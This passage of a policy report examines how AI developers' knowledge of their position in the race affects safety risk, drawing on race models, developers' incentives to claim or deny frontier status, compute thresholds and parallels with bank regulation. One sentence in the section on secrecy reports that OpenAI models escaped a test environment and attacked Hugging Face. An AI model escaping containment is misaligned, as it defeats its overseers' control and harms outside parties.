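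**Each team knows only its own capability.** Strong teams expect to win even if they take precautions, while weak teams take more risks to improve their chances. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/2, up to a maximum of 1.

**Every team knows every capability.** Only the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ, now matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must reduce its own safety below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is therefore 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

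For two teams, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give these overall risks of disaster.

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 1, µ = 4 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 8% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 23% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to developers' situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison is between the bottom two rows.

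In the µ = 4 column, making capabilities public almost triples the risk. When teams know only their own capability, a disaster requires both to be weak enough to gamble (below 2), which has a 25% chance. When everything is public, a disaster requires only that the teams be within 1 of each other, which has about a 44% chance. At lower enmity and µ, as in the last column, public knowledge is safer.

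The result depends on strong assumptions. The highest score always wins, so the smallest reduction in safety can decide a close race. Only the winner's safety matters, and the teams choose once without being able to respond to each other. The teams also never hold false beliefs. They may not know a rival's capability, but they know that they don't know it, unlike DeepSeek if it sincerely believed it was two months behind.

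The formulas can still show what a false belief would do. With two teams and e = 1, a leader that is truly 1 ahead can win with complete safety. If it wrongly believes its lead is 0.3, it reduces its safety to 0.3 and creates a 70% risk of disaster that it did not need to take to win. If the true lead is instead 0.3 and the leader believes it is 1, the leader takes full precautions and its score falls by 1. The runner-up, which knows the true gap and expects the leader to know it too, takes no precautions, so it wins and disaster is certain. Both mistakes are dangerous here, even though the second makes the leader itself more careful.

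### Luck, hostility and the loser's safety

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up for two states racing to build a military technology, but they add luck. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better score always wins and the model turns into the one from 2013.

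Luck can reverse the effect of making capabilities public. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, making capabilities public raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it when m is below that, where a lower m means more luck. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut corners to win. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves the odds of winning only slightly, so the first effect is stronger.

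Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology refines an existing one and progress is predictable. AI probably fits that description better now than in 2023. Anthropic, for example, was confident enough about its next models to declare a threshold met on the basis of expected progress. If AI does fit the description better, the case for keeping positions private is stronger. But changes of leader like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that luck and unexpected methods still matter.

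In one of the paper's historical cases, a false claim led the United States to underestimate its relative position and begin a rapid, expensive missile build-up. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper argues that credible information might have prevented the race.

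The launch of Sputnik the same year illustrates the opposite danger. It showed Washington that the two countries' satellite programmes were close, and President Eisenhower gave the American one a higher priority. These cases, chosen as illustrations for the paper, make the mechanisms plausible but don't test the model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, and the risk rises whatever the states know about each other. This version is closer to frontier AI, where companies in second and third place also train and release powerful models.

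Hostility affects what a developer does when it believes it is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a trailing state won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work in which a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. So a developer that underestimates its position could become more cautious or take more risks, depending on how badly it wants to stop the leader from winning.

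People in a laboratory version of the race tended to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits contributed to unsafe choices, beyond the participants' general appetite for risk. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster in the race models hurts everyone.

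### When rivals can respond

Companies watch each other and adjust their safety levels over time instead of choosing once, which makes information more useful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Each firm may be willing to keep pace with safety research if it expects the other to race as soon as it sees a violation.

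Keeping models secret weakens that threat. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and firms keep new models secret for six months. A firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to the safe pace gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before the rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the secrecy is short enough. If the risk is very low, the firms race anyway, and if it is high enough, restraint can survive however long the secrecy lasts.

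This version of the model overstates the case for secrecy because it assumes that AI creates no danger until a firm deploys it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so internal models can do harm before rivals know they exist.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more mixed conclusion about firms that cannot restart after stopping. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but it can backfire when the firms only half trust each other. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first.

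These models differ mainly in what a firm can do with the information. In a single decisive contest, a firm that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. If the contest continues and firms can punish each other for speeding up, the same knowledge can help them hold back.

A regulator can correct developers' mistakes without publishing a ranking by telling each developer privately whether the rule covers it. In the 12-month example, a covered developer would learn that it was within a year of the leader, but not whether the gap was one month or eleven. Publishing the threshold for the factor-of-ten compute rule would reveal much more, because anyone could multiply the threshold by ten to find the size of the largest training run.

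## Why developers claim or deny frontier status

A developer that knows its position fairly well may still want to describe it differently to different people. Telling customers and investors that a model is at the frontier helps sell it, but telling a regulator the same thing can lead to tests, reporting requirements and fines.

### What the claim is worth

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which has backed the startup Magic, says the company "is training frontier models to build an AI software engineer" and aims to automate AI research. Magic's own safety policy, which METR quotes, lists automated AI research among four threats that could require strong safeguards, so the same ability that attracts investors would also bring safety duties.

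Amazon makes a similar claim about Nova, the family of models it sells through its cloud service. Companies use the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to describe how they manage AI risks. Asked there how it classifies risks, Amazon wrote that Nova models "deliver frontier intelligence and industry leading price performance". Amazon didn't name a benchmark or a rival, so nobody can check the claim, and Sexton's list of frontier models for Third Way includes no Amazon models. CAISI could at least check DeepSeek's test results, which put DeepSeek two months behind the leaders instead of eight.

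Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, also markets to governments. It offers its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* to American agencies through the reseller Carahsoft, as a white paper on managing AI risk. The document explains how the company manages risk, but it also serves as sales material. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write frontier audits into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. This would give companies a commercial reason to accept frontier status along with its duties.

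Frontier status also helps with hiring, if Amodei is right that recruits' preferences influence rival companies. And it gets a company into the Frontier Model Forum, which asks applicants for evidence that they can develop or deploy frontier models. Amazon uses the Forum to exchange information about threats with other developers, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) cites the Forum as a source of good security practice.

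Frontier status can also give a company influence over the law. Lawmakers in California, New York and Brussels all drew on frameworks that companies had already published. If a company's existing practices become the legal minimum, it has little to change, while its competitors may have to change a lot. Companies can also gain such influence without frontier status. Cohere, for example, is a founding member of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, and contributes to other security standards, but it hasn't set any threshold for catastrophic risk.

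One statement can be both a boast and a warning. In November, Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that it had met its threshold for automated research. This disclosed a serious risk, but it also meant that Anthropic expected its models to improve about twice as fast as before.

### What a denial saves

Companies must repeat much of the paperwork for as long as they stay in the regulated class. California expects large frontier developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This work is a small expense for Google but might take up a noticeable share of a startup's staff time. Brundage and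 colleagues warn that startups unable to manage even a basic audit might give up on launching products.

Their own proposal would also give companies a reason to play down how close they are to the state of the art. It has four levels of audit. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers in general. For the companies nearest the state of the art, they recommend the next level, at which auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. A developer could therefore call itself "frontier" while denying that it was one of the leaders.

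Lawsuits give developers another reason to deny frontier status. A person suing for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a company that has formally declared that its model can help make a weapon has supplied part of the proof. However, a company that avoided testing can face the argument that it should have known about the danger. Denial probably protects a company best when it has run decent tests and found no such capability.

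Government intervention can harm a developer's business far more than paperwork does. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for 19 days. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so the case isn't clear evidence that capability alone attracts intervention. Still, developers could see that having one of the strongest models carried a new commercial risk.

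The executive order of that month may make developers more cautious about asking where they stand. They can choose to ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies as a covered frontier model, but a company that expects a yes, and expects it to cause delay, has a good reason not to ask. Not asking only helps if officials wouldn't otherwise notice the model. Anthropic could hardly have hidden Fable 5, which it had already launched.

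### Frameworks that wait for the frontier

Several companies behind the leaders have written frameworks in which the demanding work starts only when their models become capable enough. METR says these companies had not yet trained and deployed frontier models, though the companies themselves say so less directly.

Magic's condition is the most precise. It promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once its models "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", a programming benchmark. According to METR's template for pre-frontier developers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in mid-2024, scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from that spring. Magic was therefore deferring the full tests until it had roughly caught up with the leaders of the time. Because the threshold is fixed, Magic's commitment stays the same even if rivals' models improve.

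Magic also promised to halt development if it passed the threshold before its tests were ready. That makes the threshold a serious commitment, but a company scoring 51% might have to stop work while one scoring 49% could continue. The choice of prompts, or of which month's problems to use, could account for that difference.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, first tests its models on inexpensive public benchmarks for a particular danger, such as biology. If a model scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the danger threshold, the G42 model "will be presumed to be below the capability threshold". Unlike the EU's presumption, which brings models into a stricter regime, G42's uses a comparison with another model to keep them out.

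The comparison is sensible when both scores are fair. If test questions have leaked into G42's training data, its model will look stronger than it is and face extra testing, which is a safe mistake. Poor testing is more dangerous because it lowers the score and can exempt the model from the extra testing. G42 would therefore save money by doing the preliminary tests badly, whether or not it meant to.

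Microsoft assesses models in two stages. It runs preliminary tests on any model that falls under frontier laws such as the EU's, California's and New York's, and on any model it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used for the base model. If it doesn't know the base model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. It thoroughly assesses weapons, hacking and similar risks only for a "model demonstrating frontier capabilities", a phrase it doesn't define.

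Tying the first stage to the law means that a successful denial to one regulator could remove a voluntary safeguard everywhere. Suppose Microsoft trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and persuaded the European Commission that it posed no systemic risk. The model would also be below the American thresholds, so it might no longer qualify for Microsoft's own preliminary tests.

The safety duties in Amazon's framework apply to "frontier models developed by Amazon", but the main text does not define "frontier". Amazon told the OECD that it assesses Nova models against the framework's thresholds, so its marketing and safety duties are consistent at least for Nova. The missing definition matters more for future models, because Amazon could exclude one without breaking any stated rule.

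Cohere (2025) calls its models "cutting-edge" and doesn't claim to be behind anyone, but it rejects the kind of threshold that other frameworks use. It argues that research on catastrophic risks is immature. Studies of biological risk, for example, tend to look at access to information and ignore the later steps in making a weapon, and they don't systematically compare AI with an ordinary internet search. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

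This argument had some merit in early 2025, at least for biology. It is much less convincing for hacking, which CAISI now measures routinely. Cohere's launch rule is also a poor substitute for a threshold. Cohere considers a model ready if tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. A new model that is much better at helping attackers could pass, because an unwanted new ability counts as a regression only if someone has written a test for it.

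METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of NVIDIA and Naver either. NVIDIA assigns risk categories according to a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Naver, a South Korean internet company, plans to test for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if a model's performance has grown sixfold. Neither approach requires the company to decide whether it has reached the frontier. Mistral has long marketed its models as frontier AI, but METR's index listed it among the Seoul signatories that had not published a framework.

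### One model, several answers

A company can tell buyers that it is at the frontier and tell regulators that it isn't without lying to either. For example, a company with $300 million in revenue might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations that matches the best model of nine months ago on general benchmarks.

| Who is asking | Test | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | None that everyone accepts | "Frontier performance" is arguable |
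| Frontier Model Forum | Better than every model in wide use for 12 months | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| European Commission | Presumed to qualify above 10^25 operations | Yes, unless the company rebuts it |

A company can give different answers about its frontier status in its advertising and its legal position because the two refer to different tests. An outsider who compared them might suspect fraud, but would need to know which test each statement referred to.

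But if a company makes contradictory claims about the same ability, the Commission could use its advertising against it, because a rebuttal has to rest on the model's capabilities. For example, the company might advertise that its model matches the leaders at finding software vulnerabilities, then tell the Commission that the model is far behind in hacking. This risk gives companies some reason to keep their marketing vague, as Amazon did with "frontier intelligence".

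### The law on misleading statements

American securities law prohibits false statements of important facts to investors and half-truths that leave out what they need to know. This applies to private companies raising money as well as to listed ones. But courts usually dismiss vague boasts as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. "We train frontier models" is probably puffery unless the company attaches a number or a ranking to it.

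The rules are stricter for the documents in a public share offering, where investors can sue the company over an important misstatement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A company about to sell shares therefore has a strong incentive to disclose a possible problem early. This may help explain why Anthropic first warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold and soon afterwards told them that it had, even though its safety policy gave it a reason to delay saying so.

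Regulators and prosecutors have so far acted on cruder claims about AI than claims of frontier status. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors by telling them that AI completed purchases that contractors were making by hand.

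These cases depended on facts that investigators could check, such as who was actually placing the orders. No public case seems to have depended on whether an AI developer misdescribed its distance from the frontier. Such a case would be harder to prove, since a prosecutor would first have to establish what "frontier" meant in the developer's statement.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation.

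The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers only companies that are already frontier developers. It does not cover a startup that exaggerates its position to impress investors, so securities law would have to deal with that. The ban is also hard to apply to the opposite lie, because "our model used less than 10^26 operations" is a statement about compute and only indirectly about catastrophic risk. But a large developer that hides a frontier model this way will normally fail to publish the model's transparency report, and the state can penalise it for that instead.

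The $1 million fine may not worry a company much. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that amount about every 18 hours. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost the same company $15 million, or about 11 days of revenue. In both cases, damage to the company's reputation might deter it more than the fine, as long as somebody discovers the violation.

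### Why Anthropic said its old thresholds were a problem

Anthropic cited this kind of incentive to justify rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's summary of the argument, crossing a higher capability threshold under the old policy would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, which could mislead the public about the risk.

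The next level of safeguards would have included protecting model weights against theft by foreign governments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no plausible way to do this within about two years without pausing or slowing down nearly as much. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

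A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to stay quiet can be. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a company $2 billion in delays, and that outsiders would have a 20% chance of finding out if it said nothing. A purely self-interested company would stay quiet unless being found out would cost it more than $10 billion. If declaring the crossing led only to a $5 million outside review, a potential loss of more than $25 million would be enough to make the company declare it.

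Anthropic's record fits this reasoning but doesn't prove it. In May 2025, the company activated stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The evidence was ambiguous, and the safeguards were achievable at the time. The decision is some evidence of honesty, but it doesn't show what the company would have done if the safeguards had been years away.

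Instead of making an honest answer cheaper, Anthropic could have kept the costly safeguards and let an outside body decide when it had crossed a threshold. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 100% would reduce the loss needed to deter dishonesty from $10 billion to $2 billion. Making the declaration cheap would have a much larger effect. Anthropic therefore chose the more powerful remedy for dishonesty, but in doing so it gave up the safeguards that the threshold was supposed to trigger.

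GovAI considers an alternative in which Anthropic kept its pause commitment and used the exception for reckless rivals when necessary. This would have given the company another bad incentive, to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. GovAI's writers first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to see it more favourably, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They remain concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

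I think the incentive argument is right about the old policy but incomplete as a defence of the new one. Anthropic also removed a lower research threshold, which a model would have crossed once it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company had promised that when a model reached this threshold, it would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Explaining this would have been far less of a burden than pausing, so the incentive argument is a much weaker reason for dropping the threshold.

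The events of 2026 are a first test of whether developers make more honest declarations when declaring has fewer consequences for them. In August, even with the pause commitment gone, Anthropic's public report omitted that the company might already have passed a doubling. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, but by then METR had published its assessment and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so the declaration can't be credited to the new policy alone.

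If a developer judges its own capability, each duty that comes with frontier status makes it less likely to conclude that it qualifies. Compute thresholds reduce this problem because training logs leave less room for interpretation than test results. A regulator that wants expensive duties to start at a capability threshold probably needs someone other than the developer to judge whether the threshold has been met.

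### Staying just under a compute threshold

Developers may instead respond to a compute threshold by training a slightly smaller model to stay below it. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, such as a company's admission, a leaked plan or a regulator's finding.

The leading companies have little reason to shrink their training runs to get under the American threshold of 10^26 operations. If their largest runs use about 10^27, they would have to cut them by a factor of ten. The compute in large runs is growing fourfold a year, so that would set a company back about 20 months. A developer just behind them has more reason to do it. Cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 0.99 × 10^26 would set it back only about four weeks, and would keep a company with no other large model entirely outside the California, New York and Illinois laws.

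If many developers did this, models would cluster unusually just below 10^26, with a gap just above it. Public data can't currently reveal such a pattern because Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are too rough. A model it puts at 9 × 10^25 could easily have used anything from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to use distillation and better algorithms, which produce strong models below the threshold.

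An investigator would need a company's earlier training plans, and some record of why it changed them, to prove that it was avoiding the law. Researchers have caught banks shrinking their reported size around the dates that matter to regulators, but they could do this because banks file detailed figures several times a year. AI developers publish nothing comparable about their training runs.

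## What finance learned from designating important firms

Since the 2008 crisis, financial regulators have been deciding which firms are important enough for stricter rules. A firm is systemically important if its failure would damage the wider financial system. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021), the international standard for the largest banks, explains the economic reason for treating such firms differently. A bank pursuing its own profit has no reason to consider the losses its collapse would cause others, so it takes more risk than is good for the system. If it also expects a government rescue, it has even less reason to be careful.

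A bank classed as globally important must fund itself with more of its shareholders' money, known as capital. The extra capital ranges from 1% to 3.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, scaled by how risky they are). For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, each half-point increase requires $5 billion more capital. Globally important banks must also have debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails.

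The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, published its 2026 list of global systemically important banks on November 25. The list has the same 29 banks as in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth of five groups, called buckets, and the fifth is empty. BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third, and Japan's MUFG moved down from the second to the first.

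### A bank's share of the world total

In the process the Basel Committee describes, banks report figures to their national supervisors rather than classifying themselves. A formula turns those figures into scores, and supervisors can adjust the result using their own judgment.

The formula covers five categories with equal weight: size, connections to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. These contain 13 indicators. For each one, the formula divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks:

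score = 10,000 × Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ ÷ Xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the bank's figure for indicator i, Xᵢ is the sample total, and wᵢ is the indicator's weight. The weights add up to 1, so a bank with 1% of the total on every indicator scores 100. A bank joins the list at a score of 130 and moves up a bucket at 230, 330 and so on.

Suppose a bank has 1.4% of the total on every indicator, which gives it a score of 140. The next year it stays the same size while all the other banks grow by 10%. Its share is now 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 98.6 × 1.1), or 1.27%, so its score falls to 127 and it leaves the list even though it hasn't changed. Conversely, a bank with a 1.2% share would join the list if the others shrank by 10%, because its score would rise from 120 to 133.

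Under the factor-of-ten compute rule, Grok 3 would have had the same kind of effect on new models the size of GPT-4o, but a much larger one. JPMorgan's bucket implies it has roughly a twentieth of the world total. If it doubled in size overnight, the totals would rise by about 5% and every other bank's score would fall by about 5%. Grok 3 would have raised the compute threshold ninefold, because the threshold depends only on the largest training run. A relative AI rule based on each developer's share of all training compute would be much steadier, although someone would have to collect the figures.

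The Basel Committee notes that correcting one bank's data changes the score of every bank in the sample, because each bank's figures are part of the totals. The resulting changes have typically been too small to move a bank between buckets.

### The same banks under a fixed test

The United States applies both a relative and a fixed test to the same eight banks. The relative test, method 1, uses the Basel score and determines whether a bank is on the list. A listed bank must also calculate its score under method 2, the fixed test, and must meet whichever capital surcharge is larger.

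Method 2 multiplies most of the bank's figures by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by this year's world totals. The Federal Reserve set the coefficients using average totals from 2012 and 2013. It also dropped the category for hard-to-replace services and added in its place a measure of short-term borrowing from professional investors, who can withdraw their money quickly in a panic.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a March proposal to revise the system, the Fed chose fixed coefficients in 2015 so that a bank's score would depend only on the bank's own figures. The bank could then plan ahead and know which changes would reduce its surcharge. Supporters of fixed compute thresholds make the same argument.

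The two methods moved largely in parallel until the end of 2019. Then the pandemic and the government's response enlarged American banks' balance sheets, and the scores diverged. The proposal would tie the coefficients to the size of the American economy, which gives a third way to measure the same change. American nominal GDP grew by about 36% over those five years, so a rough calculation divides 1.18 by 1.36, giving about 0.87.

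| How the score is scaled | Change in the eight banks' combined score, end of 2019 to end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| World totals for each year (method 1) | Down 3% |
| Fixed coefficients (method 2) | Up 18% |
| Fixed coefficients adjusted for US GDP | Down about 13% |

So whether the banks became more or less important over the same five years depends on the measure used. The choice of measure has large financial consequences. A bank that scored 600 under method 2 in 2019 and grew in line with the group would have reached 708, which would have raised its surcharge by half a percentage point.

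The Federal Reserve takes the relative view, calling systemic risk "inherently a relative concept". A bank that stays the same size while the economy doubles would do proportionately less damage if it failed. This reasoning applies poorly to AI models that can help make weapons, which stay just as dangerous when rivals overtake them. It applies better to the argument about poorly understood models, because a model becomes less novel over time.

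#### The argument over updating

The Federal Reserve said in 2015 that it would re-examine the framework periodically. A 2023 proposal never took effect, and the coefficients are still based on data from 2012 and 2013. The Federal Reserve can change them without new legislation, so this is fairly strong evidence that a fixed threshold can become outdated even where the regulator has the power to update it.

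The March proposal would divide the coefficients by 1.2, to match the gap between the two methods since 2019, and then adjust them every year for growth in nominal GDP. The Federal Reserve wouldn't raise the coefficients in a long recession, because that would require banks to hold more capital at the worst time. It also asked for comments on adjusting for inflation alone, which would usually lower the scores by less.

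The banks wanted more than this. Two of their trade groups, the Bank Policy Institute and Financial Services Forum (2026), argued in June that the coefficients ignore more than a decade of economic growth, and asked for an adjustment that goes back to the original data. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) adds that the surcharge would still exceed the 1.4% that method 1 produces.

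Critics on the other side want capital requirements for these banks to go up, because their failure would now do more harm. *Risk.net* calculates in *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* that the proposal would cut surcharge capital by 10%, compared with 2.4% for a simple update of the coefficients. It also calculates that GDP indexing, had it started in 2015, would have lowered the coefficients by 39.4% by 2025, whereas dividing by 1.2 lowers them by about 17%. The choice of index can therefore matter more than the original threshold. Lawmakers who wanted to index the 10^26 FLOP threshold would face the same choice, and indexing it to the largest training run would turn it into a relative rule.

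The banks also disagree with each other. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America raised concerns about a change to the measure of short-term borrowing, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The current formula divides this borrowing by the bank's risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. If two banks each have $200 billion of such borrowing, one with $1.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 44 and one with $500 billion scores 140. The proposal would count only the dollar amount, so both would score the same. Banks with very large loan books therefore tend to do better under the current measure. AI developers would have similar reasons to lobby over whether a rule counts compute, benchmark scores or revenue.

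The rule still wasn't final on December 1, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that she expected to finish it shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### Shrinking for one night in December

Most of the Basel score is based on a bank's balance sheet on the last day of the year, so a bank can lower its score by reducing its positions for that day. Many positions last only days. In a repo, for example, a bank sells a security for cash and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards. The bank can let some repos expire in late December and start new ones in January.

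The saving can be large compared with the effort. If a bank that would score 234, just inside the second bucket, scored 228 instead, its capital requirement would be half a percentage point lower for a year. Assuming each category contributes equally to the score, the bank could reach 228 by reducing its financial connections and its complexity by about 6% each on the reporting date.

European banks seem to do this. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik estimated quarterly scores for a large sample of European Union banks and looked at how the scores moved around the year-end. Globally important banks shrank enough at the end of the year to lower their surcharges or stay off the list. They mainly cut their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate)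 and their dealings with other financial firms.

*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), by Markus Behn of the European Central Bank and colleagues, found larger year-end reductions at banks with more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Quiet financial markets in late December could explain why every bank shrinks a little, and even why banks with more adjustable balance sheets shrink more, but would hardly explain why banks with more to gain shrink more. The paper warns that banks may look less important than they are, and that their ranking may be wrong.

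Behn and colleagues also worry about other firms that rely on banks' services, because cutting those services at year-end can disrupt markets. The ECB (2023) found strong year-end declines in repo volumes at 22 large banks between 2014 and 2023. It attributes part of the incentive to cut back to the steps between buckets, since a tiny increase in a bank's score can raise its surcharge by half a percentage point, or by a full point at the top.

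Relative scores limit how much banks can gain as a group. If every bank in the sample shrank by 5% on December 31, the totals would also shrink by 5% and nobody's score would change. A bank gains only by shrinking more than the others, which pushes their scores up slightly, so gaming a relative test mainly changes how the banks rank. Under method 2, which is a fixed test, all of the banks could lower their scores at once, and this is the main way gaming distorts fixed tests.

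In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed replacing the snapshot with an average over the year. According to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the Committee asked about daily, month-end and quarter-end averages and preferred daily ones. It also said it could now rule out the seasonal explanation. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) presents causal evidence for the Committee from a special data collection. The Federal Reserve's March proposal also uses annual averages for several indicators, and it narrows the score bands to make each step smaller.

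Compute thresholds are less vulnerable to temporary changes around a measurement date, because a developer can't briefly undo the training of a model. Capability tests are more vulnerable. A company that runs its official tests on a fixed date can delay an upgrade or a new set of tools until the following week. Continuous monitoring would catch this, just as averaging a bank's repos over time reveals a temporary cut in December.

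### The $50 billion and $250 billion lines

American law also has plain size thresholds for banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the standards to apply to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

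For several years, New York Community Bancorp openly kept its assets below the first threshold, $50 billion. It held them close to $49 billion, partly by selling loans it had made, and grew past $50 billion after Congress raised the threshold. In 2023 it crossed $100 billion by buying much of a failed rival, Signature Bank. In January 2024 it cut its dividend to build up capital, citing the stricter rules for banks of its new size. One bank's history can't show how common this was, but it is better evidence of motive than a cluster of banks just below $50 billion would be, because the company gave the threshold as its reason.

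Staying small for this reason isn't necessarily harmful. If New York Community had failed in 2016, it would have done less damage as a $49 billion bank than as a $70 billion one. A developer that trains with 0.99 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 reduces the danger much less, because better data or later improvements can easily make up for a 10% cut in compute.

Silicon Valley Bank shows what can go wrong when a threshold is too high. It had about $210 billion in assets at the end of 2022, below the $250 billion threshold, so it escaped the strictest rules. It failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw their money all at once. The government protected even the uninsured deposits because it judged that the failure threatened the wider system. The bank had grown fast in a range that Congress had decided was less dangerous, and there is no sign that it was trying to stay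 below the threshold.

The Federal Reserve had tried to cover such cases. Since 2019, a smaller bank can also enter the $250 billion category if it has at least $75 billion in short-term market funding, in assets outside its banking business, or in commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. None of these thresholds measured Silicon Valley Bank's main weakness, its reliance on large uninsured deposits and long-term bonds. Brundage and colleagues suggested similar extra thresholds for AI, each covering a particular risk, but these would help only if the drafters anticipated the right risks.

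*Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks now also hope regulators will tie these thresholds to economic growth, so that they rise automatically. The Federal Reserve is drafting a plan to index the dollar thresholds in its regulations every five years. Bowman said some had not changed in four decades.

### Four firms designated one at a time

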